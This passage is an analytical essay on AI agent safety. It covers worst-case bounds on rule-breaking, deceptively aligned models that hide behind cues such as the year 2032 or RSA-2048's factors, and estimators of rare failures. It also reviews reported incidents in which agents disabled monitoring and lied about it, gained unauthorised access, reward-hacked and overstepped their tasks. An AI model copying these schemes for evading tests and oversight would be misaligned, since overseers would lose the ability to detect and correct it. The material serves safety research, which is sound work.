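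A developer can also reduce the pressure on an agent to break a rule by changing its tasks, though no similar change would deter a criminal. If the rule blocks the agent in a share $h$ of tasks, and the agent breaks it with probability $v$ when blocked, the chance of a breach per task is $hv$. An agent that is blocked on one task in 100 and breaks the rule in half of those cases has a breach rate of 0.5%. Removing half of the tasks that block it might cut the rate to 0.25%.

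Agents that don't hide their aims may also give developers some warning. CyberScoop reports that, according to OpenAI, the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people, though they add that their search could have missed stronger examples. Tests are less informative about a system that behaves well only while someone is watching.

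The argument for an adversarial standard is that once a rule stands in an agent's way, the agent's motive doesn't affect whether the rule holds. The agents in the Hugging Face incident shared discoveries, divided up the work and ran experiments that risked their own success, as a capable group of criminals might. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* similarly compares computer security, where intelligent opponents look for any flaw, with AI safety, where a system may find unforeseen ways to pursue its goal.

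It is also hard to predict which rules will get in an agent's way. Hugging Face was not an obvious obstacle to solving a benchmark task, and Wijk and colleagues say that the agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help. Of the 100 agents classified, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 44 in exploring whatever came up. Information, access and computing power are useful for almost any task, so agents may try to get around any rule that protects them.

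Some agents break rules that are barely obstacles. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents from October in which agents weakened safety monitoring during routine coding work because they took ordinary instructions as permission. One then falsely told the user it had left the monitoring in place. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

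The adversarial side has the stronger argument about barriers, because a barrier that protects something generally useful has to withstand a determined search, whoever is searching. The other side is right about how often agents reach a barrier and how much harm they do beyond it. A suitable threat model would therefore treat the agent's assigned task as the opponent's goal, all the tools the agent can use as its access, and the combined effort of every copy as its budget.

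### Bounds and rates for agents

A failure rate is enough to describe the risk from mistakes that don't help the agent succeed. If a travel-booking agent sometimes confuses two airports with similar names, a wider search for cheap flights won't make the confusion more common, unless the wrong airport is also cheaper. A rate can also describe how often tasks prove impossible, or how often the agent stops to ask for permission, as long as the developer measures it with the same search budget the agent will have when deployed.

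A developer needs a worst-case bound to claim that an agent will stay within its spending limit, remain isolated from the internet, or leave its own scoring and monitoring alone, because breaking any of these rules could help with many tasks. The developer has to show that no sequence of actions available to the agent breaks the rule, or that finding one would take more effort than all copies of the agent could make together. If neither is possible, the developer can cap the damage instead, for example by giving the agent an account with only £100 in it.

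Limiting how many plans an agent can compare sometimes lets a developer turn a measured failure rate into a bound on the chance of failure. Suppose a fraction $p$ of plans, one in a million, break a rule, and the agent can compare at most $n = 100$ plans. Then the chance that it breaks the rule is at most $np$, or one in 10,000, however the plans are scored. The developer has to count every copy of the agent, though. If 1,000 copies each compare 100 plans and a single breach is enough to cause the harm, the bound rises to 10%. The bound also assumes that each plan comes from the distribution on which the developer measured the rate, so it no longer holds once the agents start to learn from one another's failures.

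## A misaligned system that would choose when to fail

The agents that attacked Hugging Face made little effort to hide from people. A misaligned system that did hide could behave well throughout testing and misbehave only later. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research, defines a deceptively aligned system as one that is malign but pretends to be benign. Such a system has a reason to pretend, because developers who saw it misbehave would probably retrain or withdraw it, which would stop it from pursuing its goal.

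Suppose the system misbehaves only when it sees a certain cue, which appears in a share $\tau$ of tests, and that it then misbehaves with probability $v$. Let $q$ be the developer's initial probability that the model is deceptively aligned, and assume that an aligned model never misbehaves. After $n$ independent tests without a failure, Bayes' rule changes that probability to

$$\frac{q\,(1-\tau v)^n}{q\,(1-\tau v)^n + 1 - q}.$$

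If the cue never appears in tests, $\tau$ is 0 and the result is $q$ for every $n$. A developer who started at 10% should still be at 10% after a billion clean tests. By contrast, a developer who thought there was a 10% chance that the system fails at random on one query in a thousand should be down to about 0.5% after 3,000 clean tests. The rule of three still bounds the failure rate on the test distribution, but that distribution leaves out the situations in which the model would misbehave.

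A misaligned system that is willing to wait may not need a cue for when to fail. The Alignment Research Center points out that a model usually spends much longer in deployment than in training, so it could misbehave at random, rarely enough to get through training. If it misbehaved on average once in ten million queries, a million tests would have about a 10% chance of catching it. In deployment, at a million queries a day, it would misbehave about once every ten days.

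### A model that waits for 2032

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the centre's work, Jacob Hilton gives the example of a model that works out the current year from what it reads, such as the dates on newspaper articles. The model does exactly what its developer wants if the year is before 2032, and something completely different from then on.

Testers could change the dates on today's articles, but a real article from 2032 would differ in other ways too. If the text names an unlikely president, a capable model may detect the inconsistency and identify the test. A developer who could inspect the model's internals might instead find the part that checks for 2032 and remove it. Without such access, the developer has to produce an article that the model treats as genuine.

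The Alignment Research Center argues that testers might still detect a deceptively aligned model, because even one that is very good at spotting tests will probably mistake a test for real deployment occasionally. Large-scale harm takes a complicated series of actions that a benign model is very unlikely to take by accident. A deceptively aligned model should therefore have a higher probability of catastrophic behaviour in testing than a benign one, even if that probability is only one in a trillion. Testers who could estimate probabilities that small could tell the two models apart, even if their estimates were imprecise.

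### Christiano's relaxed goal

Paul Christiano, whose theoretical agenda the centre pursues, argued in 2018 that good average performance is not enough for powerful systems because they could quickly do irreversible damage, and that developers also need to ensure a system will not fail too badly in a new kind of situation, or with some small probability in a familiar one. He thought the difficulty of doing this was one of the most likely reasons alignment might prove impossible for systems built with familiar machine-learning methods.

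Christiano's goal was a model that never fails catastrophically, meaning in a way that people could never recover from. He distinguished benign failures, in which a system meets something new and handles it badly, from malign failures, in which the system remains competent but works towards a goal that nobody intended. Benign failures may be serious, and an attacker may be able to exploit them, but he thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule them out in the worst case. Under this standard, a hospital's assistant could still get a dose wrong, but it could never help to seize control of the hospital.

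He was hopeful partly because this goal is much narrower than perfect behaviour, so a model might meet it with plenty of margin. He also thought people could use AI assistance to build an overseer smarter than the model they are training, which could recognise malign outputs. His third reason was that training makes a model capable only through what it does on the training data. A malign failure takes capability, so, he argued, the parts of the model that produce it must be active during training, under conditions that lead to good behaviour. The model in Hilton's example checks the year on every input, so inspectors might find the check in ordinary data without guessing the cue.

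Christiano admitted that the line between benign and malign failures can blur. For example, a system might predict people's preferences slightly wrongly, then search for the strategy that best satisfies its prediction. The original error is benign, but the search leads the system to competently pursue the wrong goal, much as the haulage agent's search magnified a small error in its scoring. Christiano thought all the techniques he considered were very difficult, but he had not seen a convincing reason that any of them must fail.

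### Adversarial training and the inputs it misses

One of those techniques is adversarial training, the usual way to reduce rare failures. Developers search for inputs that make the model fail, train it to respond properly to them, and repeat the search on the new version. People, other AI systems or both can do the searching.

The method corrects only the failures that someone finds. Christiano illustrates this with a case in which the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. A year of searching would find 24 failures, and a search a thousand times as long would find only about ten more. Since the world is far more varied than any test, people would eventually encounter failures that no developer could have found.

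A further problem, which the Alignment Research Center points out, is that a deceptively aligned system may behave well whenever it suspects it is in training. Even if testers wrote an article that convinced Hilton's model it was 2032, training on that article might just make the model better at recognising fakes instead of removing the hidden behaviour.

Some researchers make the search easier by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, instead of the input, so they don't need to find an article that would produce those activations. Christiano thought the difficulty was deciding how much the search should be allowed to change. If it can change too little, it will miss failures that could really happen, and if it can change too much, it could make any model fail.

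### Estimating a probability without an example

Low probability estimation, the Alignment Research Center's alternative, tries to work out how likely a catastrophe is without finding an input that causes one. In its illustration, a detector calls an action catastrophic only if the action scores too high in 20 respects at once. Suppose researchers find a feature inside the model that drives each score, and each feature is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability

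$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}.$$

The researchers can calculate this without seeing all 20 together or knowing what input would activate them. Hilton describes a similar approach to the 2032 model. One part of the model might check the president's name while two others check other details, and an inspector might see that the model would misbehave if all three checks passed at once.

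To automate the calculation, a program could treat the model and the detector as one network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. It would start with an approximate description of how the inputs vary, such as their averages and correlations. It would then work out how each layer of the network changes that description, and use the result to estimate the probability that the network outputs 1.

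The centre considers this version fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how earlier layers computed their results. For example, suppose one layer computes the answer to a complicated yes-or-no question about the input, and the next layer recomputes it and checks that the two answers match. They always match, but if the program treats them as independent coin flips, it will estimate a 50% chance of a match.

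The method also needs a reliable detector. By default, the centre proposes using a weaker AI system that people trust, giving it extra time and letting it question the stronger system about its actions. Even a small chance of catching each catastrophic action might be enough to tell a deceptive model from a benign one. But if the stronger system can identify catastrophic actions that the detector can never catch, it could take only those and receive the same low estimate as a benign model.

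### From a broad distribution to a later one

Testers don't know what an article from 2032 will look like, but Hilton suggests that they could randomise the details they can't predict. Suppose a convincing article has to get five details right, and the testers choose each at random from 100 options, one of which is correct. One article in ten billion will get all five right. A sample of a million articles would have a one in 10,000 chance of including one, but an estimator that could detect a failure probability of $10^{-10}$ would work without one in the sample.

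A low enough estimate on this broad distribution would also limit the failure rate in 2032. Let $D$ be the testers' distribution and $D'$ the distribution the model meets later, with failure rates $p$ and $p'$. If no input is more than $K$ times as likely under $D'$ as under $D$, each failing input contributes at most $K$ times as much to $p'$ as to $p$, so

$$p' \le K p.$$

In the example, every article in 2032 has the correct five details, so $K$ is ten billion if the articles are otherwise the same. If the failure rate under $D$ is at most $10^{-13}$, the rate in 2032 is at most one in a thousand. A model that misbehaves on every convincing article would fail at a rate of $10^{-10}$ under $D$, a thousand times the allowed maximum.

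The inequality holds whether the change in distribution comes from the passage of time, an attacker or the model's choice of when to act. It gives no protection against inputs that $D$ can't produce, because $K$ is then infinite. In the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton therefore propose a distribution wide enough to give a nonzero probability to every input the model could receive in deployment. They add that catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that a benign model could not cause one by accident on such varied inputs.

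### Tests on small language models

In a paper at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on transformers (the usual design for language models) with one, two and four layers. In these tests, a catastrophe meant that the model predicted a particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely next one. They used eight input distributions, including random English words and fragments of computer code, and drew each token of an input independently.

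To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. They then selected up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimator about 65,000 runs. A token with a probability of one in ten million would have less than a 1% chance of appearing in 65,000 random samples.

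Two of the methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately, while the other accounted for how tokens interact.

The other two methods used what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation. They ran the model on ordinary samples, fitted a distribution to its final activations or scores, and extended that distribution to the rare event. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other split the activations from each sample into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, as though the parts were independent, which turned about 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A sorting trick avoided checking each one individually.

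To score an estimate $\hat{p}$ of a true probability $p$, they used the loss

$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1.$$

An exact estimate scores 0, one ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions, so lower is better.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
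| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, tokens together | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat both kinds of activation extrapolation at every model size. The recombination method's advantage over a constant guess fell from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four, which is discouraging for using it on much larger models. More samples improved its performance, but it levelled off below that of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the recombination method's assumption of independence.

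Even so, the Alignment Research Center is more interested in activation extrapolation. Importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, so it doesn't help when they are too hard to find. If developers trained a model to lower an importance sampling estimate, they would essentially be doing adversarial training again. Extrapolation could in principle detect a failure that no search can find, although these experiments did not test such a case.

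### Scoring the estimators again

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (July 2026) questioned how the earlier experiments scored the methods. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which gives an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer with a real model would not have those probabilities, which the estimator is supposed to supply.

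Parulekar and Liu's loss stays finite at zero, so they can score the original estimates:

$$B(p,\hat{p}) = \int_p^{\hat{p}} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low has about the same loss as one ten times too high. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula is Wu and Hilton's loss.

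They also introduced an estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, an event with a one in a billion chance can be split into nine steps that each have a one in ten chance, given the step before. The estimator starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, generates new ones near them, and repeats until some produce the token.

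When the loss function penalized over- and underestimates about equally, the new method beat every earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. A developer who mainly fears missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer a less accurate estimator that tends to overestimate.

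The reference figures are uncertain too. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four examples, which gives a standard error of roughly 48%. The new method can also include activations that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds on harmful behaviour.

### Cues that testers cannot produce

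*Low Probability Estimation*, a critical essay by a former researcher at the centre (Hilton's talk has the same title), repeats an old example of Christiano's in which a model waits for the prime factors of RSA-2048. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes, and nobody can currently factor it. The model doesn't need the factors in advance, because it can multiply any two numbers it sees and check the result. It could behave well until computers become powerful enough to factor the number and someone publishes the factors.

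A tester who tried random numbers of the right length would have less than a one in $10^{300}$ chance of guessing a factor. Even if an estimator measured that probability correctly, it would be too small to affect training much. The centre acknowledges that its present approach would miss such cues. It hopes to develop estimators that account for everything the model knows about what it will encounter, including that the factors will probably appear one day.

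A more general obstacle is that accurate estimation is at least NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no fast method to work in every case. The Alignment Research Center replies that rough estimates may be good enough. It gives the example of a logical formula with three conditions on five yes-or-no variables. Each condition holds for seven-eighths of the possible settings, so if we treat the conditions as independent, the chance that all three hold is

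$$\left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^3 \approx 67\%.$$

The true figure is 20 out of 32, or 62.5%. Such shortcuts work well if the conditions are effectively random, but training does not produce a random model. The centre hopes to start with an estimate for a random model and then update it with all the information used to train the real one.

Hilton accepts that an estimator may need help to do this, because there may be no efficient way to detect a trigger that someone has hidden in a model. The centre's conjecture therefore allows the estimator to receive a hint that points out the relevant structure. He said trained networks contain much more structure to find, so the centre's researchers had gone back to simpler networks with random weights, where their methods could beat sampling in some cases.

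### Objections about distributions and scale

The author of *Low Probability Estimation* also doubts that the method could predict failures in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves only if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability

$$\left(\frac{2}{10{,}000}\right)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-12}.$$

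But untrue prompts may also tend to be unkind. If one in a hundred untrue prompts also has the other two properties, the actual rate is two in a million, or 250,000 times the estimate, and a sample of 10,000 would probably include no such prompts. The correlation comes from how people write prompts, so inspecting the model might not reveal it.

The centre answers that estimates need only be as good as the model's own knowledge. This seems reasonable for a deceptive model, which has to recognise its opportunity to use it. It helps little with accidental failures, which the model may predict no better than its developer does. After a year at the centre, the essay's author still could not explain what it would mean to know as much as the model.

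In the version described as most promising in the essay, developers would use the estimate as a training signal rather than as a real probability. An adversary would look for distributions on which the estimate is high, and training would then reduce it. According to the essay, research on simpler forms of this will probably be fairly useful, but a model trained against an imperfect estimator could learn to get low estimates without becoming safer. Christiano had a similar worry about using internal inspection to remove failures, because repeated training might leave only the ones that inspectors can't understand.

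The experiments are also very far from the intended use. Wu and Hilton point out that a simple filter could block a single forbidden token. But the failures that worry developers involve long outputs and actions in the world. The essay's example of a harder problem is estimating the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least a hundred words and ends with a particular threat. Too many unlikely stories could lead to that ending to account for them all, and if the model can search the web, the chance also depends on what it finds there. This is a stronger objection than the small size of the test models, because a method could work on a larger model and still be unable to cover everything the model might read.

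### An average-case estimate with a worst-case purpose

Low probability estimation is an average-case tool because it estimates $p$, the probability of failure under a stated distribution. It is meant to help assess the worst case, and by the inequality $p' \le Kp$ it could do so if the developer had an upper bound on $p$ that holds even for hidden cues and a value of $K$ that covers every situation the model might wait for. Current estimators give only a best guess at $p$, and for a cue like the factors of RSA-2048, $K$ would be more than $10^{300}$.

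*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* recommends that, when systems are optimising against people, we look for ones we can strongly argue are infallible. A low estimate from any current method is far too weak to support that argument, because it could mean either that the model is safe or that the distribution left out the cue that would make it fail. A high estimate may be a false alarm, but it is easier to act on because a developer could investigate the part of the model that produced it before anyone finds an input that triggers the failure.

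## Do present language-model failures look random or targeted?

How present models fail partly determines whether developers should plan for a model that chooses when to fail. A failure rate describes the risk fairly well if the failures are mostly random mistakes, but if they tend to serve some goal, the rate can change as soon as the goal changes or the model meets a new obstacle to it.

Suppose a company tests a bookkeeping agent by having it reconcile the same month's accounts, which are £500 short, a hundred times. Repetition across runs is a possible but unreliable sign that a failure is targeted. An agent that reads British dates in the American order will make the same mistake in every run, even though the mistake serves no aim. An agent that is trying to make the books appear to balance might invent a repair bill in one run and a refund in the next, so its false entries would vary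 even though they all serve the same aim.

Failures are stronger evidence of targeting if they serve a goal. If slips are as likely to widen the £500 gap in the books as to narrow it, the chance that ten independent slips all narrow it is one in 1,024. Even if all ten do, the agent may not have known its entries were wrong. An honest agent that rechecks its work until the books balance will catch mistakes that leave a gap but miss those that happen to close it.

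It also helps to check whether the agent behaves consistently within a single run. An agent that invented the bill on purpose may later call it genuine and change other records to match, but an agent that made it up by mistake might do the same, since it reads its own earlier work. The clearest evidence of intent is written reasoning that shows the agent knew the bill was false.

### Error as squared bias plus variance

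Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far errors repeat across runs. They gave a model the same task many times and split its expected error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For a set of tasks $i$,

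$$\text{Incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}.$$

A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

The measure is simplest for coding tasks, where each run either passes or fails an automatic test of the code. If the model fails one such test in a share $w$ of its runs, then

$$\text{Bias}^2 = w^2, \qquad \text{Variance} = w(1-w), \qquad \text{Incoherence} = 1 - w.$$

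A model that fails the test every time scores 0 for incoherence, and one that fails it in a tenth of its runs scores 0.9. The score doesn't depend on why the model fails. An agent that deliberately wrote the same faulty line in a tenth of its runs would also score 0.9, and would score higher still if it did so less often.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on the KL divergence. Two other versions produced similar patterns.

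They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as its willingness to let people change its goals. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they collected three answers with each of ten sets of worked examples, so the variance reflects changes in the prompt as well as chance.

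### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. The researchers grouped questions by average reasoning length and compared the errors across groups. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

They therefore also compared answers to the same question. They split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length, and the attempts at each software repair at the median number of actions. In both cases, the longer half was substantially more incoherent but about as accurate, so the difficulty of the question can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, because a model might reason for longer in runs where it has already become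 confused.

Instructing a model to reason for longer had a different and much smaller effect. It improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think the extra reasoning may help models notice and correct mistakes, but the companies don't publish how these settings work.

Averaging several answers also helped. Averaging $E$ independent answers divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged, and o4-mini's answers followed this pattern in groups of up to 32. Averaging is less useful for agents, because actions they have already taken, such as paying a bill, can't be averaged.

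The attitude questions come closest to testing for a stable hidden goal. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample. A model with an open, consistent preference for staying switched on would presumably have given much the same answer each time, so the variation is modest evidence against such a preference. It is weaker evidence against a preference the model had reason to conceal.

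These results matter for handling accidents even if they reveal little about motives, because they show when a second attempt is likely to help.

### Mixed results for larger models

The evidence on model size is much more mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the second trend as noisy. When the researchers grouped science questions by reasoning length, all sizes of Qwen3 had nearly the same incoherence at a given length.

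Larger models were clearly more incoherent in an artificial experiment. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves a point step by step towards the bottom of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models ended closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of their remaining error. They interpret this as the models learning the right objective faster than the ability to pursue it reliably.

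The paper also cites an earlier survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent goal explained each one's behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. With eleven raters, the survey is better evidence of how people use the words "intelligent" and "coherent" than of how AI systems will behave.

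*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical online essay, argues that the results lean against the claim that larger models are more incoherent. It cites tests of another model family, Gemma 3, where incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. The essay also objects to the artificial experiment because the smaller models missed the target for lack of ability. Some got stuck partway, which lowered their variance and made them look more coherent. That kind of bias has little in common with a capable system pursuing the wrong goal.

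The criticism seems right that the size results can't show whether much more capable systems will fail consistently. The trend comes from models of up to a few tens of billions of parameters, and it changes direction with the difficulty of the question. The finding about longer reasoning holds across many more settings, and Hägele and colleagues call it their most robust result.

### The industrial-accident prediction

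Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained it to have. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They reason partly from the experiments. If errors become less consistent as tasks get longer, and developers give AI longer tasks, inconsistent errors should account for a larger share of failures. They also argue that a language model is by nature a system that moves from one state to the next, and that very few such systems move steadily towards a goal. Training has to make the model a good optimiser and also give it the right goal, and it could fail at either.

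The essay's reply, which its author got from Claude Opus 4.5, is that language models write grammatical English even though very few such systems do. Developers train systems to finish long and difficult tasks rather than picking them at random. A commenter on the essay adds that the industry measures its progress by how well models stay on course over longer periods.

The researchers also argue that variance builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. This can't be the whole explanation, because a steady bias also builds up, and faster. Suppose one agent strays by one metre per step in random directions, while another drifts by ten centimetres per step in the same direction. After 100 steps, both are typically about 10 metres off. After 10,000 steps, the first is typically about 100 metres off and the second is a kilometre off. A small but persistent wrong goal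 could therefore matter more on long tasks, even if most errors on short tasks are random.

### What the measure leaves out

The essay mainly objects that the measure doesn't capture the ordinary meaning of "incoherence". Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Variance accounts for at least 99.9% of this model's error, so it scores as almost wholly incoherent, but the score doesn't measure what the model is trying to do. If the second number is the squared bias, these figures describe a model that fails a pass-or-fail test in one run out of a thousand. The model might fail that run by chance, or because it was the only run in which failing would achieve something. The measure also gives a perfect coherence score to a broken model that always gives the same answer.

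The essay also argues that the paper "basically assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers". Hägele and colleagues describe misalignment as a failure that produces consistent, undesired outcomes. But a deceptively aligned system might make only ordinary, high-variance mistakes in tests, and its scores would then match those of a well-meaning model that made the same mistakes.

The researchers accepted several of these points in a reply to the essay. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. They had not studied how many errors models make, or whether the errors within a single run are consistent with each other, and they agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment. The later version of their blog post uses the term "error incoherence" and describes the findings as "a piece of evidence"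 about future failures.

The paper examines whether errors repeat across attempts, but not whether an error serves a goal or whether the agent acts consistently with that goal during a run. For the bookkeeping agent, this analysis could show that the invented entries differ between attempts, but it would not detect that they all hide the same £500.

Their theory does leave room for targeted failures. They divide bias further:

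$$\text{Bias} = \text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

The first term is the gap between what the model does and what training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what training rewarded and what the developer wanted. The researchers think the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. They worry that the second gap will dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in ways the developer didn't intend.

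### METR's catalogue of incidents

Reward hacking is common in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). The catalogue began as material for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR published in May 2026 after examining internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

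| Incidents in the catalogue | Number |
|---|---|
| All incidents | 44 |
| Overreach and deception together | 25 |
| Steps that might have fooled the user even on closer review | 5 |
| Effective steps to disable monitoring or erase logs | 0 |

The 25 cases are hard to explain as random slips, because an agent that exceeds its task and then misleads the user about it has done two things that fit together. The Hot Mess experiments did not measure this kind of consistency within a run.

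The catalogue can't show what share of all failures are targeted, because METR included only failures that looked deliberate. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own capability tests, in which it judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and kept the most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes as well as how its models behave. Companies shared the last two incidents anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour, so such tests don't explain the incidents.

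METR says routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents, but its catalogue includes only incidents that someone detected. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed much more severe cases or not reported them. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, also did the detailed scoring within each level of severity, often from very short public descriptions.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the task or appear to have finished it. This fits a pattern in which agents search for ways to succeed but have no intent to harm.

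### Developers' findings in September 2026

Unlike METR's catalogue, Anthropic's search for incidents covered a known number of records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to the announcement, as quoted by Willison (2026), the incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. That is a failure rate of about one run in 23,500. The four runs may have shared a task that pointed them towards that organisation, in which case the repeated target would reflect the task rather than any lasting aim of the model.

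According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. If Claude believed the instructions, its actions were targeted but the harm to outsiders was an accident. In August, Anthropic scanned a set of transcripts that its first search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a fair failure rate, because most of those runs may have had no access to anything outside the test.

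After those disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the report released with the models, attributes the change to recent incidents that had made the company less certain.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on the company's automated audit of behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits it had been given. Anthropic had extended its tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, though it says the testing still has limits.

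OpenAI reported the opposite trend the following week, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it overcome obstacles.

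The model finished more tasks and also overstepped more limits. This suggests a change in its aims or persistence more than a general increase in random error, since we wouldn't expect random error alone to increase both. The model's inaccurate accounts of its work are harder to interpret, because a model that lost track of a long session would also misreport what it had done. The news reports don't cover how often its false statements made its work look better or what its reasoning showed.

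Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests, and their reports don't give rates that can be compared. But a newer model overstepped less in one case and more in the other, so greater capability does not seem to always increase overreach. OpenAI apparently thinks further training can change it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that the company will look for the root cause and train the same underlying model with rewards for correct behaviour.

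### From a shortcut to a long-term plan

An agent that cheats on a test and hides it may have a goal that lasts only until the test is over. A deceptively aligned system needs a goal that persists across tasks, and must be willing to give up an opportunity now for a better one later. Evidence of such long-term planning might include agents that do worse on their current task to gain lasting influence, or that pursue the same unauthorised aim across unrelated tasks. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents did sacrifice their own chance of passing, but the main aim appeared to be to learn how an automated scorer worked.

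METR knows of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. It also found that agents were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering, and that the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning for hard tasks, which monitors can read. But METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, though they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. That judgement covers models from February and March 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

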